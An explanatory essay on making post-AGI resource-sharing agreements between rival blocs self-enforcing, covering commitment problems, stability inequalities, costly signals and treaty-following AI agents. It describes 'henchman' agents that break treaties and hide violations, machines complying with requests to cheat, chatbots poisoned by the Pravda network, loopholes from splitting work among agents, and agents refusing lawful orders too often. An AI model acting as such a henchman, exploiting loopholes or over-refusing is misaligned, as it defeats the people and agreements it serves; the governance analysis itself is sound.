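# Mechanisms that could make resource-sharing agreements self-enforcing after AGI

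## What the agreements would promise and why a stronger party might break them

A resource-sharing agreement is a promise that rival states or blocs make, before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, about how they will divide the wealth, territory and power that follow from it. AGI means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Some researchers expect such systems to take over the work of improving AI itself, which would speed up progress sharply in what they call an intelligence explosion. A country that entered this period slightly ahead might come out of it far ahead.

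In the extreme case, one party gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to get its way against all others and to keep doing so. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as enough to achieve complete world domination, which may be much harder than destroying one's rivals. The advantage depends on what those rivals have, so a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Researchers dispute whether AI could give anyone such a lead.

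A leader in AI would possess model weights and compute. The weights are the very large set of numbers that make up a model. Developers arrive at them by training, which means running examples through the model and adjusting the numbers until its output improves. The weights fit in a file, so a thief or an insider can copy them. Compute means specialised chips and the processing they do, and it is needed to run or alter the model. The leading developers use many thousands of chips at once, in large buildings that draw a lot of power, so compute is much harder to steal or hide than a file. Whoever holds the weights and enough chips can run many copies of the model at once and retrain it to behave differently.

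Suppose two blocs, A and B, agree today that whichever of them leads after AGI will keep 70% of the newly usable resources and leave 30% to the other. These resources might include sunlight captured in space or minerals that nobody could reach before. Neither bloc knows which of them will lead.

### Why sign before anyone knows who will lead

The fullest case for signing early is in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The argument is the ordinary one for insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract while nobody knows whether lightning will strike the house, but once it has struck, no contract would benefit them both.

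In Forethought's worked example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. One will gain a decisive lead and end up with 10,000 units, while the other will fall to 1. Both value every tenfold increase equally (a logarithmic utility function), so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. A party with probability p of winning therefore values the gamble as much as a guaranteed 10^(4p) units, which is 100 units at even odds. An even split would guarantee each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

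The gain shrinks as the odds become lopsided. The table gives the guaranteed amount each side would need to prefer a deal, and how much of the 10,000 units is left after both have received it.

| Chance that A wins | A must get at least | B must get at least | Left over to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

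An even split suits both sides as long as each has roughly an 8% to 92% chance of winning. On the same assumptions, the favourite prefers an agreement under the 70/30 rule until its chance of winning passes about 96%, because the rule lets the winner keep more. At even odds, getting either 7,000 or 3,000 units under that rule is worth about as much as a guaranteed 4,583.

Waiting also reduces the expected surplus from a deal, even if the odds might swing back. Suppose the chances are even today, and next year's news will move them to 90/10 in one direction or the other. The surplus falls from 9,800 units to 6,016 whichever way the news goes. Forethought proves more generally that if today's estimate reflects everything both sides know, the surplus can only be expected to shrink. A favourite may still want to hold out because its bargaining position improves with time, but the weaker side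 can offer it a larger share to sign now, leaving both better off.

All of this rests on assumptions, and some of them matter a lot. Two parties who valued every unit equally would find nothing to gain, because a coin toss for 10,000 units would be worth about 5,000 to each of them already. The two sides also have to agree on the odds. If each believed that it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand 6,310 units and no division could satisfy both. Rivals have misjudged each other that badly before. The political scientist James Fearon recounts, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), that Russian leaders in 1904 were almost sure they could beat Japan while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. (On Forethought's figures even that pair could have found a deal, which says something about how strong the assumed aversion to risk is.)

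Forethought says that states would need much more powerful means of enforcing international agreements than they have now. It ranks deals between great powers as the most promising of the early deals it considers, but also the least tractable. Damage to reputation and one-off sanctions restrain states now, but they would mean little to a state that could win a decisive lead by breaking its word. Forethought is still "more hopeful than not" that some combination of new mechanisms could work. A reader of the shorter version, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, was less hopeful, and objected that history is full of powerful parties dishonouring earlier deals.

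### Why the promise may not hold

An agreement is self-enforcing when, without an outside enforcer, each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off or is beyond its power. The first condition is familiar from economics. *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) describes agreements in which no third party decides whether a breach has occurred or assesses the damage, and the victim's only recourse is to end the agreement. Each side weighs what it would gain by defecting (breaking the agreement, openly or in secret) against the future benefits it would lose once the other side found out and ended the agreement.

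That recourse works between, say, two firms that will need each other next year. It works much less well when one party is about to become far stronger than the other, because of the commitment problem. A party cannot make its promise believable if it will later be both able and tempted to break it. Fearon's model of preventive war gives the standard account. In each of infinitely many periods, two states divide something of value. State A can demand a share, and state B can accept or go to war. A's chance of winning a war is about to rise.

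Suppose a shared resource yields 1 unit of value each year and each year of delay reduces value by 10%, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. A and B are evenly matched now, but from next year A would have an 80% chance of winning a war. Each side would lose 1 unit by fighting. A permanent even split is worth 5 to each side and a war now is worth 4, so both prefer the split.

But next year a war will be worth only 1 to B, so A can then demand 90% of everything, since the remaining tenth is just enough to keep B from fighting. B can foresee this. The most A can give B today is all of this year's value, which, together with a tenth of each later year's value, comes to 1.9. Fighting now gives B 4, so B attacks. In Fearon's notation, B attacks whenever δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is B's cost of war and δ is the discount factor,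 here 0.9.

A would sincerely like to promise an even split, but both states know that A will be free to ignore that promise next year. This problem arises even if neither state lies or misreads the other and A is not greedy or hostile. Fearon's example is Russia before 1914, which might have wanted to promise Austria and Germany restraint in the Balkans as its army grew. He judges that such a deal was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

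Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and fights over strategic territory. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the parties save by staying at peace. In the example above, peace saves 2, because the stream is worth 10 and a war would leave the two sides with 8 between them. The amount that A can secure by force rises from 4 to 7, or 6.3 after discounting. This shift of 2.3 is larger than the 2 saved by peace, so the bargain fails. An intelligence explosion could produce a very large and very fast shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence, concludes that the commitment problem adds to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

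AGI differs helpfully from these models because neither bloc yet knows which of them is rising. That uncertainty makes the 70/30 deal attractive to sign, but it gives neither bloc a reason to keep the deal later. Once A knows that it leads, honouring the agreement means giving up 3,000 of Forethought's 10,000 units. The penalty needed to outweigh that loss has to be calculated separately.

Repeated dealings are the usual way to discourage broken promises, since a party that cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow. Fearon explains why this can fail, using two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce, however long they expect to share a town, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate. A bloc facing a rival with a decisive lead may be in much the same position. It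 could respond to cheating by ending the agreement, but that might not deter the leader.

Fearon notes, however, that a rising state can have good reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so may spare it an attack. He sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its neighbours make matching gains. If A could bind itself before it became strong, in a way that B could check, B would have some reason to trust A's promise.

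### A promise that failed and an enforcer that held

On 5 December 1994 Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum. Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons it had inherited, some 1,900 warheads according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Once Held 1,900 Nuclear Warheads* (2025). In exchange, the other three offered assurances about its security. Ukraine had asked for guarantees, but Washington refused that word because it implied a commitment to use military force, according to *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, from Stanford's CISAC. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. By then Ukraine had no warheads to bargain with, and Russia had had two decades to rebuild its army. Mathers (2025), in *Ukraine peace deal will hinge on security guarantees*, expected assuring Ukraine's security to be perhaps the hardest part of any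 peace deal.

This case is easy to overstate. Ukraine gave up something closer to a bargaining chip than a working deterrent. The launch codes had stayed in Moscow, and Mariana Budjeryn, interviewed in the Arms Control Association's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, doubts that the arsenal would have deterred Russia anyway, because the intercontinental missiles had ranges of 10,000 kilometres and more, which left few credible targets in a country next door. *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* points out that Belarus and Kazakhstan received the same assurances from the same three powers. Their later histories went quite differently, so the wording cannot have decided whether Russia kept its word. The memorandum contained nothing that would stop Russia, or automatically punish it, once it chose to defect.

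The American states instead created an enforcer over themselves. Under their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax them, and they often failed to pay. The constitution that took effect in 1789 gave the federal government the power to tax and its own army, and barred the states from keeping troops or warships in peacetime without Congress's consent. The states thus handed the federal government most of their hard power, the weapons and other physical means one party can use to compel another.

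When eleven states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, the federal government brought them back by winning a devastating civil war. The states also had advantages that A and B lack. When they united, they had just fought a war on the same side, and none was about to become stronger than all the rest combined.

### What a mechanism would have to do

Rival powers show no sign of forming such a federation, so researchers have looked for technical substitutes. Each is a way for A and B to bind themselves to the agreement while they still want to.

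The blocs could deploy treaty-following AI, meaning AI agents that obey their owners except where an instruction would breach a named treaty, so that a leader could not turn its AI workforce against the agreement. They could equip each AI chip with a security unit that enforces agreed rules by proving what the chip is computing or blocking computations the parties have forbidden. They could require several parties' cryptographic signatures for any change to those rules, so that the leader could not secretly change them. They could also divide custody of compute and model weights, so that no single party held everything it needed to run the most powerful models.

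Any of these could do one or more of three things: detect a breach, punish it, or make it impossible. Detection is the most familiar. Satellites and on-site inspections monitored compliance with the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, and a chip that reported its own workload could do something similar for AI. Punishment requires a penalty that the leader cannot avoid. Forethought suggests AI systems that would retaliate in proportion to the offence, or that could damage the defector's own assets from within. If a breach were impossible, A might pull ahead and want B's 30%, but it would lack something it needed to take it, perhaps a share of the weights that B had held all along.

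## When keeping the agreement pays the leader

If A can still break the agreement, A will keep it only if keeping it is worth more to A than breaking it. Aarne and Petrie (2025) express this comparison as a single inequality in *Part III* of a series of reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), which are proposed security units on AI chips. They consider an agreement to limit how countries develop and use AI, but the calculation also applies to an agreement about sharing the proceeds.

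### The stability condition

Each bloc can keep the agreement or secretly break it. Once one bloc discovers that the other has cheated, it abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race begins. Aarne and Petrie value keeping the agreement at 1 for each side, winning the race at U, and either losing the race or a catastrophe at 0. The race ends in catastrophe with probability D, perhaps because the winner loses control of its AI or because the rivalry turns into a great-power war. Otherwise, the bloc that defected first wins with probability W.

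The first defector therefore collects U only if the race stays safe and it also wins, which makes its expected payoff U(1 − D)W. Defection does not pay as long as

U(1 − D)W < 1.

W depends mostly on how quickly a breach comes to light. If B notices almost at once, the two blocs start the race nearly level and W is close to 0.5. If A can build up a long lead in secret, W could be much higher. (It also matters whether the parties rely on verification or on rules built into the chips.)

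Aarne and Petrie estimate U for two kinds of state. A state that values territory and other resources linearly, so that twice as much is worth twice as much, would have a U between 2 and 10, depending on the share it could expect under the agreement. A state that cares little for anything beyond its present holdings and position would have a U near 1. They settle on 1.5 as a reasonable middle. They assume D is at least 0.1, partly because the median respondent in a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers saw at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those respondents were allowing for the possibility that countries would coordinate, so the risk without coordination should be higher.

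With U = 1.5 and D = 0.1, the condition becomes 1.35W < 1, so the agreement holds while W stays below 0.74. A would need odds of about three to one before cheating looked worthwhile, which Aarne and Petrie think is very unlikely if monitoring works quickly. The limit on W is quite sensitive to U. Cutting D to 0.05 lowers the limit only to 0.70, but raising U to 2 lowers it to 0.56, where a modest head start is enough to tempt A to cheat.

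The same inequality applies to the decision to sign, with W replaced by the bloc's chance of winning without an agreement. That chance is high for a bloc that is already ahead. If it is 80% and U is still 1.5, the bloc would want to join only if D were above one sixth. If D is lower, B can offer A better terms, which raises the agreement's value to A and so lowers U.

The simplifying assumption that losing the race is worth nothing is too strong, as Aarne and Petrie admit. States would probably rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.2, the limit on W in the main example would fall only from 0.74 to 0.70. For a party that is certain to win, the limit would not change, because that party never receives the loser's payoff.

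### A leader that is sure to win

With a decisive lead, W = 1 and the condition becomes U(1 − D) < 1, or D > 1 − 1/U. At U = 1.5, the chance of catastrophe has to exceed one third before the leader prefers to keep the agreement.

Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U, which does not follow from their inequality. The printed and correct thresholds agree at U = 2 but diverge quickly. At U = 4, the printed version would make the agreement safe against any defector once D passed 25%. The correct figure is 75%, and just above 25% a breach would still be worth about 3 to a sure winner. The error does not affect their limit of 0.74, which comes from the inequality itself.

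Under the 70/30 deal with A in the lead, A gets 7,000 of Forethought's 10,000 units by keeping the agreement, and all 10,000 by breaking it unless the breach fails and A loses everything. If A values resources linearly, U is 10,000/7,000, or about 1.43, and A keeps the deal only if the chance of losing everything is more than 30%. If value grows with the square root of resources, 10,000 units are worth 100 and 7,000 are worth about 84, so a chance of about 16% is enough for A to keep the deal.

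The table extends the calculation to other splits. The last column uses the logarithmic values from Forethought's example and assumes that a ruined leader is left with 1 unit, as the loser is in that example.

| Leader's share | Linear value | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 29% | 7.5% |
| 70% | 30% | 16% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 1.1% |

*The chance of ruin that a breach must carry before a leader who is sure to win would rather keep the agreement.*

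The numbers fall from left to right because breaking the deal means risking the 7,000 units A already has to gain another 3,000. If A is risk-averse, the first few thousand units matter far more to it than the last few, so even a small chance of ruin makes the gamble a bad one. The deal is more stable still if A's aim is satiable, meaning that a limited amount would fully achieve it. If 5,000 units were enough for everything A wanted, B's share would add nothing, U would be 1, and any risk at all would deter A. Risk aversion gives both blocs a reason to sign early and also makes the deal easier to keep.

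Two things weaken this conclusion. First, a leader whose material wants were met might still want B's share for other reasons, such as security, if it feared that B could use its 3,000 units to catch up. Second, risk aversion helps deter a breach only when the penalty is uncertain. If A knew that it would lose a fixed fraction of the 10,000 units by breaching, that fraction would have to exceed 30% to deter it, whatever its attitude to risk, because A would compare what remained with the 7,000 units it would have under the agreement.

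In the original model, the 30% chance of ruin comes from the race, but a party with a decisive lead has largely stopped racing. It can slow down and test its systems, and by definition its rivals can no longer do it unacceptable harm. Aarne and Petrie notice a version of this problem in their own inequality, which implies that if D is large enough, nobody would defect even if they were certain to win. They call this "obviously unrealistic", because a defector that sure of winning could give up some of its dominance to develop more safely. So D tends to shrink as W approaches 1. For the leader to face a serious penalty, someone must have arranged it beforehand in a form the leader cannot later undo.

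### Signals that an aggressive party can copy

B cannot observe how much A would gain from a breach. If A is content with its 70%, it would like to prove this, because B might otherwise attack while it still can. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive lead. One answer is a costly signal, an action whose cost either lets others infer something about the state that takes it or changes what that state will later want to do. The paper distinguishes four kinds by when the cost is incurred and whether later behaviour affects it.

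| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | A public pledge, with damage to its reputation if it reneges |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its word | Assets in escrow with a third party |

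Patell and Guest adapt a standard signalling game to test them. Only A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. A sends a signal, and B decides whether to attack. If B holds off, A acquires a decisive lead and decides whether to use it. In an example with invented numbers, each side loses 20 in a war. If A broke the agreement, an aggressive A would gain 30, a restrained A would gain nothing, and B would lose 80, because it might lose its independence. Suppose that B attacks unless it sees the signal.

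If the sunk cost is 10, a restrained A will accept it, since losing 10 is better than losing 20 in a war. But an aggressive A will accept it too, then collect 30 for a net gain of 20. Raising the cost to 25 makes matters worse, because the restrained A would rather fight while the aggressive A still gains 5. The aggressive party has more to gain from avoiding an early war, so it will always accept a higher cost than the restrained one. Installment costs fail in the same way, because A incurs them however it behaves.

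Tying hands and reducible costs work differently, since they make the breach itself expensive. If breaking its word would cost A 25, an aggressive A still breaks it and gains 5. At 30 the profit is gone, and both types keep the agreement. B has still learned nothing about A's character, but it no longer needs to. Patell and Guest show that this holds in general: such a commitment works if and only if the cost is at least as large as the gain from using the lead. (Tying hands or reducible costs could also reveal which type A is, but only if an aggressive A would rather fight now than own a decisive lead it could not use.)

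The leader has to set aside the penalty from what it owns today, but the penalty must still deter it after AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. In Forethought's example, each bloc now controls 10 units, and breaching the 70/30 deal would later gain the leader 3,000. Even if the leader staked everything it owns now, the penalty would equal only a third of one percent of that gain. An escrow therefore has to hold something that keeps its value or grows along with the leader.

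Reputation has the same weakness, because a state with a decisive lead may have little need for other states' trust. Its own voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary, particularly if they profited from it. Patell and Guest think reputation would probably still matter somewhat, since a country might prefer prospering alongside others to ruling them as a tyrant, but they judge that this is probably not enough to make a pledge credible by itself.

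Their second difficulty is the type shift problem. Signalling models usually assume that a state's aims stay fixed, but governments and the people in them change, and the prospect of overwhelming power may itself alter what they want. In the formal version, a restrained A becomes aggressive with probability p before it gains its lead, and B prefers to attack whenever p exceeds the cost of war divided by B's loss from a breach. In the example above, this ratio is 20/80, so B attacks if it thinks the chance of such a change is above 25%. A penalty big enough to deter the greediest government A might ever have would still deter A after a change of government. But if B trusts A only because of who governs it now, the next election or succession could destroy that trust.

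These results are bleak partly because the game assumes that A will certainly gain a decisive lead. Real adversaries may doubt that such a lead is possible, that A is on course to get one, or that A would use it against them. If B thought each of these had a 50% chance of being true, given the one before, it would see a 12.5% risk of a breach, half the level that would provoke an attack in the example. A modest signal might then be enough to avert a preventive war. It would still do little to make the leader share resources after winning, which is the harder part of a resource-sharing agreement. For the hardest case, Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which are steps taken now to make a later breach impossible or nearly so, but they expect these to need major technical advances.

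### Racing at an expected loss

In the models so far, a high risk of catastrophe has helped the agreement by making defection less attractive. Several other models of the race to AGI give similar results. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that choose simultaneously whether to accelerate. If the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks, both are likely to accelerate even though both would prefer mutual restraint. If the perceived risks are larger, cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

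In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, while in a stag hunt, each side wants to cooperate if the other will. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates where one turns into the other. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover comes at a 10% risk of catastrophe. Those stakes correspond to a U of about 1.11 on Aarne and Petrie's scale, where 1 − 1/U also gives 10%, an independent check on the corrected threshold. The crossover does not depend on how bad it is to lose, because a state that is sure its rival will hold back does not fear defeat and weighs only winning against catastrophe.

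Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, show how much depends on that assurance. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, and it regards Chinese dominance or a Chinese loss of control as just as disastrous as its own loss of control. A state that puts survival first will build, because building is the smaller risk. It would hold back if it thought the chance of China going ahead was under 10%.

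*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first posted in December 2025) models an extreme case of the fear of coming second. Two rivals decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays the cost of development and takes the whole prize if the system turns out to be safe. If it turns out to be unsafe, both rivals suffer the same catastrophe.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, development costs 10, and there is a 20% chance of ruin, in which each side loses 500. Whoever goes first can expect 80 from the prize, less 100 for the risk of ruin and 10 for development, which comes to −30. The other side can expect −100, because it bears the same risk with no chance of the prize. Going first is therefore better than going second by 70, even though both lose. If each side lost 1,000 in a ruin instead, the two figures would be −130 and −200. The difference would still be 70,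 because the expected loss from ruin is the same for both sides.

Tan calls the range of prizes over which rational parties race at an expected loss the "suicide region". Here it runs from 12.5, above which going first beats going second, to 137.5, above which deployment is worthwhile in its own right. Doubling the loss from ruin raises the upper end to 262.5 and leaves the lower end unchanged. A greater danger therefore widens the region, the opposite of what Aarne and Petrie's inequality implies.

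The two models disagree because they assume different things about what happens if one party holds back. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the alternative to defection is an agreement that both sides are keeping, so nobody races or runs the risk. In Tan's model, the rival deploys, and holding back does nothing to avert ruin. Tan points out that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while the newer model describes one already under way. Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows the same difference. A nuclear power survives if both it and its enemy refrain from a first strike, so the prospect of a more destructive war does make an attack less attractive.

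Tan's result and Aarne and Petrie's are special cases of one model, in which x is the chance that the rival will deploy even if the first party waits. Tan's result is the case where x is 1, and Aarne and Petrie's is the case where x is 0. With the original numbers, going first is worth −30 and waiting is worth −100x, so waiting is better whenever x is below 30%. If the loss from ruin is 1,000, waiting is better whenever x is below 65%. The size of that loss therefore matters again once there is some chance that the rival will hold back, and a larger loss favors waiting. Verification is valuable to both sides even without a penalty, because it lowers x.

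However, a party that thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's has an extra incentive to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If A puts the risk at 20% if it goes first and 40% if B does, waiting is worth −200x, and A will wait only if x is below 15%. Each side may think its own work is safer, in which case the most worried parties have the strongest reason to hurry.

Tan's problem doesn't apply to a party that already has a decisive lead, since it no longer fears coming second. The stability condition applies to that party. The suicide region matters before anyone leads, when an agreement could collapse because each bloc expects the other to abandon it. According to Tan, monitoring helps in this period, but only for a while. As long as monitoring shows that B is years from AGI, A has time to be careful. Once it shows that one side is close, the other may rush out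 an unsafe system rather than lose.

Tan's remedy for that last sprint is to share the prize, as a resource-sharing agreement would. If the second party received half, nobody would gain by going first. The 70/30 deal would not be enough in the example, because going first would be worth −54 and going second −76. The second party would need about 44% to remove the incentive to race. But a more equal split is harder to enforce afterwards. If the leader values resources linearly, deterring it from taking the rest requires a 30% chance of ruin when it keeps 70%, and a 44% chance when it keeps 56%. The promised share can also reduce the incentive to race only if B believes, during the race, that A will hand it over after winning.

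## AI systems trained to uphold a treaty

A government needs officials, soldiers and engineers to seize a mine or withhold a shipment, and some of them may refuse, resign or call a journalist. After AGI, AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little further instruction) could do most of that work. Whether A could break the 70/30 deal would then depend largely on which orders its agents carry out. If B knew that those agents would refuse to break the deal, it would have more reason to believe A's promise.

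### Agents that only obey

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe shows in *Law-Following AI 3* how agents without such limits could prevent a deal. In his example, two firms close to building AGI, X and Y, consider splitting the profits if both adopt a minimum set of safety measures, so that neither has to race. X worries that Y will build an agent to maximise Y's share value. That agent could create a second agent that secretly earns money and sends cheques directly to Y's shareholders. The money might never pass through Y, so X would have trouble recovering it even after finding out. Y's agent might also corrupt the courts, making X's legal claim worthless. X foresees these risks and rejects the deal, although nobody at Y has ordered anything illegal.

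O'Keefe proposes law-following AI, meaning agents that obey their owners except where this would break the law. Two firms making an agreement would promise that every sufficiently advanced agent they train, use or profit from will follow the law, and a neutral inspector sworn to secrecy could check this. The firms would instruct their agents to treat the agreement as binding on the agents themselves, and would generally ensure that all their agents gave it full effect. In a dispute, neither firm could use AI that the other lacked, because this could give it a much better lawyer. Any ambiguity would count in favour of tighter limits on the agents and their owners. O'Keefe concedes that such a deal would probably not be watertight, but thinks it would give both firms much more assurance.

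Unlike X and Y, A and B have no court above them. Maas and Olasunkanmi adapt the idea to states in *Treaty-Following AI*, with a treaty in place of national law. They call an agent that is loyal to its state but ignores the law a "henchman", and they expect henchmen to break treaties more readily than human officials do. An official may balk at an order that seems wrong, or leak it, and has to consider foreign sanctions, prosecution and the views of the next government. These concerns would do little to restrain a henchman, which may also be better at hiding violations. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which people became more dishonest when they delegated tasks to machines, and machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

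AI agents willing to break the agreement would also hurt a government that meant to keep its word. If one of A's agents broke it without orders, B could not easily tell, and would probably assume that A had ordered the breach.

### How a treaty-following agent would decide

AI companies already train models to follow a written document of principles. Maas and Olasunkanmi propose using a treaty instead. The agent would consult the treaty before accepting a goal and again before each doubtful step. Their worked version uses a chain of thought, the notes that some models write while solving a problem. They offer this version as a simple way to test the idea, not necessarily the most robust one, and they consider today's agents too brittle for the job.

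Suppose A has pulled ahead and operates a fleet of solar collectors in space. The treaty entitles A to 70% of all "newly usable resources", and A's energy ministry tells the agent that manages the fleet to send home 80% of the power. The agent checks whether the order raises a treaty issue, finds the clause on shares, and considers its plausible readings. None allows 80%, so the agent refuses. It can also suggest a lawful alternative, such as sending home 70% and asking B to renegotiate.

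A determined ministry would phrase the order more cleverly. It might tell the agent to send home 70% and spend another 10% on building new collectors, which A would own. The treaty may have no clause that settles whether power spent on expansion counts towards A's share.

By default, the agent would apply the rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). These rules also bind states that never ratified the convention, including the United States, because they are customary law. An interpreter has to read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also has to consider the parties' later agreements, how they have applied the treaty in practice, and any other relevant international law that binds them both. If the result is still obscure or absurd, the interpreter can turn to the records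 of the negotiations. If only one reading would let the treaty work, the interpreter should choose it. That principle counts against the ministry, because a party that could spend unlimited power on "expansion" could reduce the other's 30% to nothing.

The agent then estimates how likely the order is to breach the treaty and compares this with the level of legal risk the parties have agreed to accept. If the limit were 10%, the agent would refuse an order it judged 85% likely to breach the treaty and carry out one it judged 4% likely to do so. A full analysis before every action would take a lot of computation, so Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could work as law-abiding people do, relying on habit most of the time and looking up the law when in doubt. Agents could also consult stored reasoning from similar cases.

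Some of the evidence these rules call for is easy to fake. A party could flood the internet with false accounts of how the two blocs had been applying the treaty, hoping the agents would take them for established practice. Maas and Olasunkanmi point to the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false claims of this kind at least a third of the time. The parties could instruct their agents to trust only authenticated records, which would make this attack much harder.

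Partiality is harder to remove. A treaty often has several defensible readings, and a government's lawyers look for the one that suits their client rather than the best one, which a neutral judge would look for. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents with no regard for their interests. A's agent might therefore allow the extra 10% for expansion, while B's agent would call it a breach. O'Keefe's rule for ambiguities would help, since it would resolve the doubt against whichever bloc gave the order.

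The blocs could also write their own rules of interpretation, which the Vienna Convention permits. They could define "newly usable resources" and state how to count power spent on construction. Because AI agents can read very long documents, the treaty could be far more detailed than usual, with clauses that take effect only if a particular technology appears. No text covers everything, though, so Maas and Olasunkanmi also suggest a special tribunal whose rulings the agents would follow. By ruling on hypothetical cases, it could settle the question of the collectors before anyone launched one. But judges can depart from what the parties intended. The World Trade Organization's judges took on a larger role in interpreting its founding agreement than the text gave them, and states later contested that role.

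### What refusal would give B

Maas and Olasunkanmi expect their scheme to ease three problems with agreements about advanced AI. The one most relevant to resource sharing is the fear that the leader will break its promise once its lead in power is large enough. They think treaty-following agents could make promises to share AI's benefits "nearly irrevocable". This would also help with the type shift problem that Patell and Guest describe, since a greedier government that came to power in A would inherit agents that still refused to breach the deal.

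However, agents that only refuse unlawful orders can't stop A from breaching the treaty by never ordering anyone to send B its power. The treaty would have to address this, for instance by forbidding the agents to send any power to A unless B's 30% went out at the same time. A would then have to share, give up the whole 10,000 units, or find someone else to run the collectors.

Intrusive monitoring is another of the three problems. To be sure A was complying, B would want to see A's orders to its agents, but A would not want to reveal its secrets. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that this conflict has undercut arms control agreements before. If the limits are inside the agents, B no longer needs to read A's orders, provided it can verify that the agents have those limits and keep them.

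Shared benefits are also relatively easy to monitor. B would soon notice a missed delivery, whereas it might struggle to prove who carried out a cyberattack, and a breach inside A's own networks could stay hidden for much longer. But B can count only what it receives. If 3,000 units arrive, B cannot tell whether the total was 10,000, as A claims, or 14,000, which would make B's share only 21%. The agents that keep A's accounts therefore matter as much as those that run the collectors.

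The remaining problem is loopholes. A henchman would search for them on A's behalf, while an agent that takes the treaty's purpose seriously would reject most of them. But a sophisticated agent could still reason that the treaty doesn't bind it, because treaties bind states. The simplest remedy is to name the agents in the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi would also hold each state responsible for whatever its agents do. They think this requires only a modest reinterpretation of existing law, without making AI systems legal persons.

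Dividing the work among agents creates a subtler loophole. One agent could send 70% of the power home while another sold the surplus to a private company and a third bought it back for the ministry. Each might judge its own step lawful. A similar loophole exists if the treaty covers only some of A's agents, because the ministry could give the order to another department, or to a contractor whose agents had never seen the treaty. The scheme also doesn't stop A from building an agent without these limits.

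### What worried the lawyers

More than forty scholars of law, computer science and related fields discussed law-following AI at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) summarise the discussion in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. It was intended to be critical and mostly concerned domestic law, but several of the doubts raised also apply to treaties.

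One question is how strictly an agent should obey a treaty. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules, and automatic enforcement can apply rules more aggressively than legislators ever expected. States also tolerate small breaches of treaties, and an agent that shut down the collectors because A's share had reached 70.01% would be a nuisance. But even slight leniency matters when the stakes are this large. In Forethought's example, a tolerance of one percentage point is worth 100 units, ten times what either bloc owns today.

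Participants also asked whether an agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose. The answer matters to A and B because the ministry's "expansion" order might be allowed if the agent followed only the wording. It is also not obvious how the parties could test an agent's legal judgment. AI grades on law school exams have risen quickly. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022, while a later model, o3, earned several A+ grades. But what counts as a good legal argument is partly a matter of opinion, and published judgments often leave out the reasoning that actually produced them, so they make poor material for training and testing. Maas and Olasunkanmi report that in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law, judges gave AI-written submissions average to superior marks without knowing that AI had written them, but found their legal analysis weak.

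An agent can also refuse too often. The workshop's example was an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to fire on a lawful target, endangering the soldiers who rely on it. The laws of war depend on judgments that are hard to formalise, such as how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. A would therefore have good reason to exempt its military agents from the treaty, and those are the agents that could take B's share by force.

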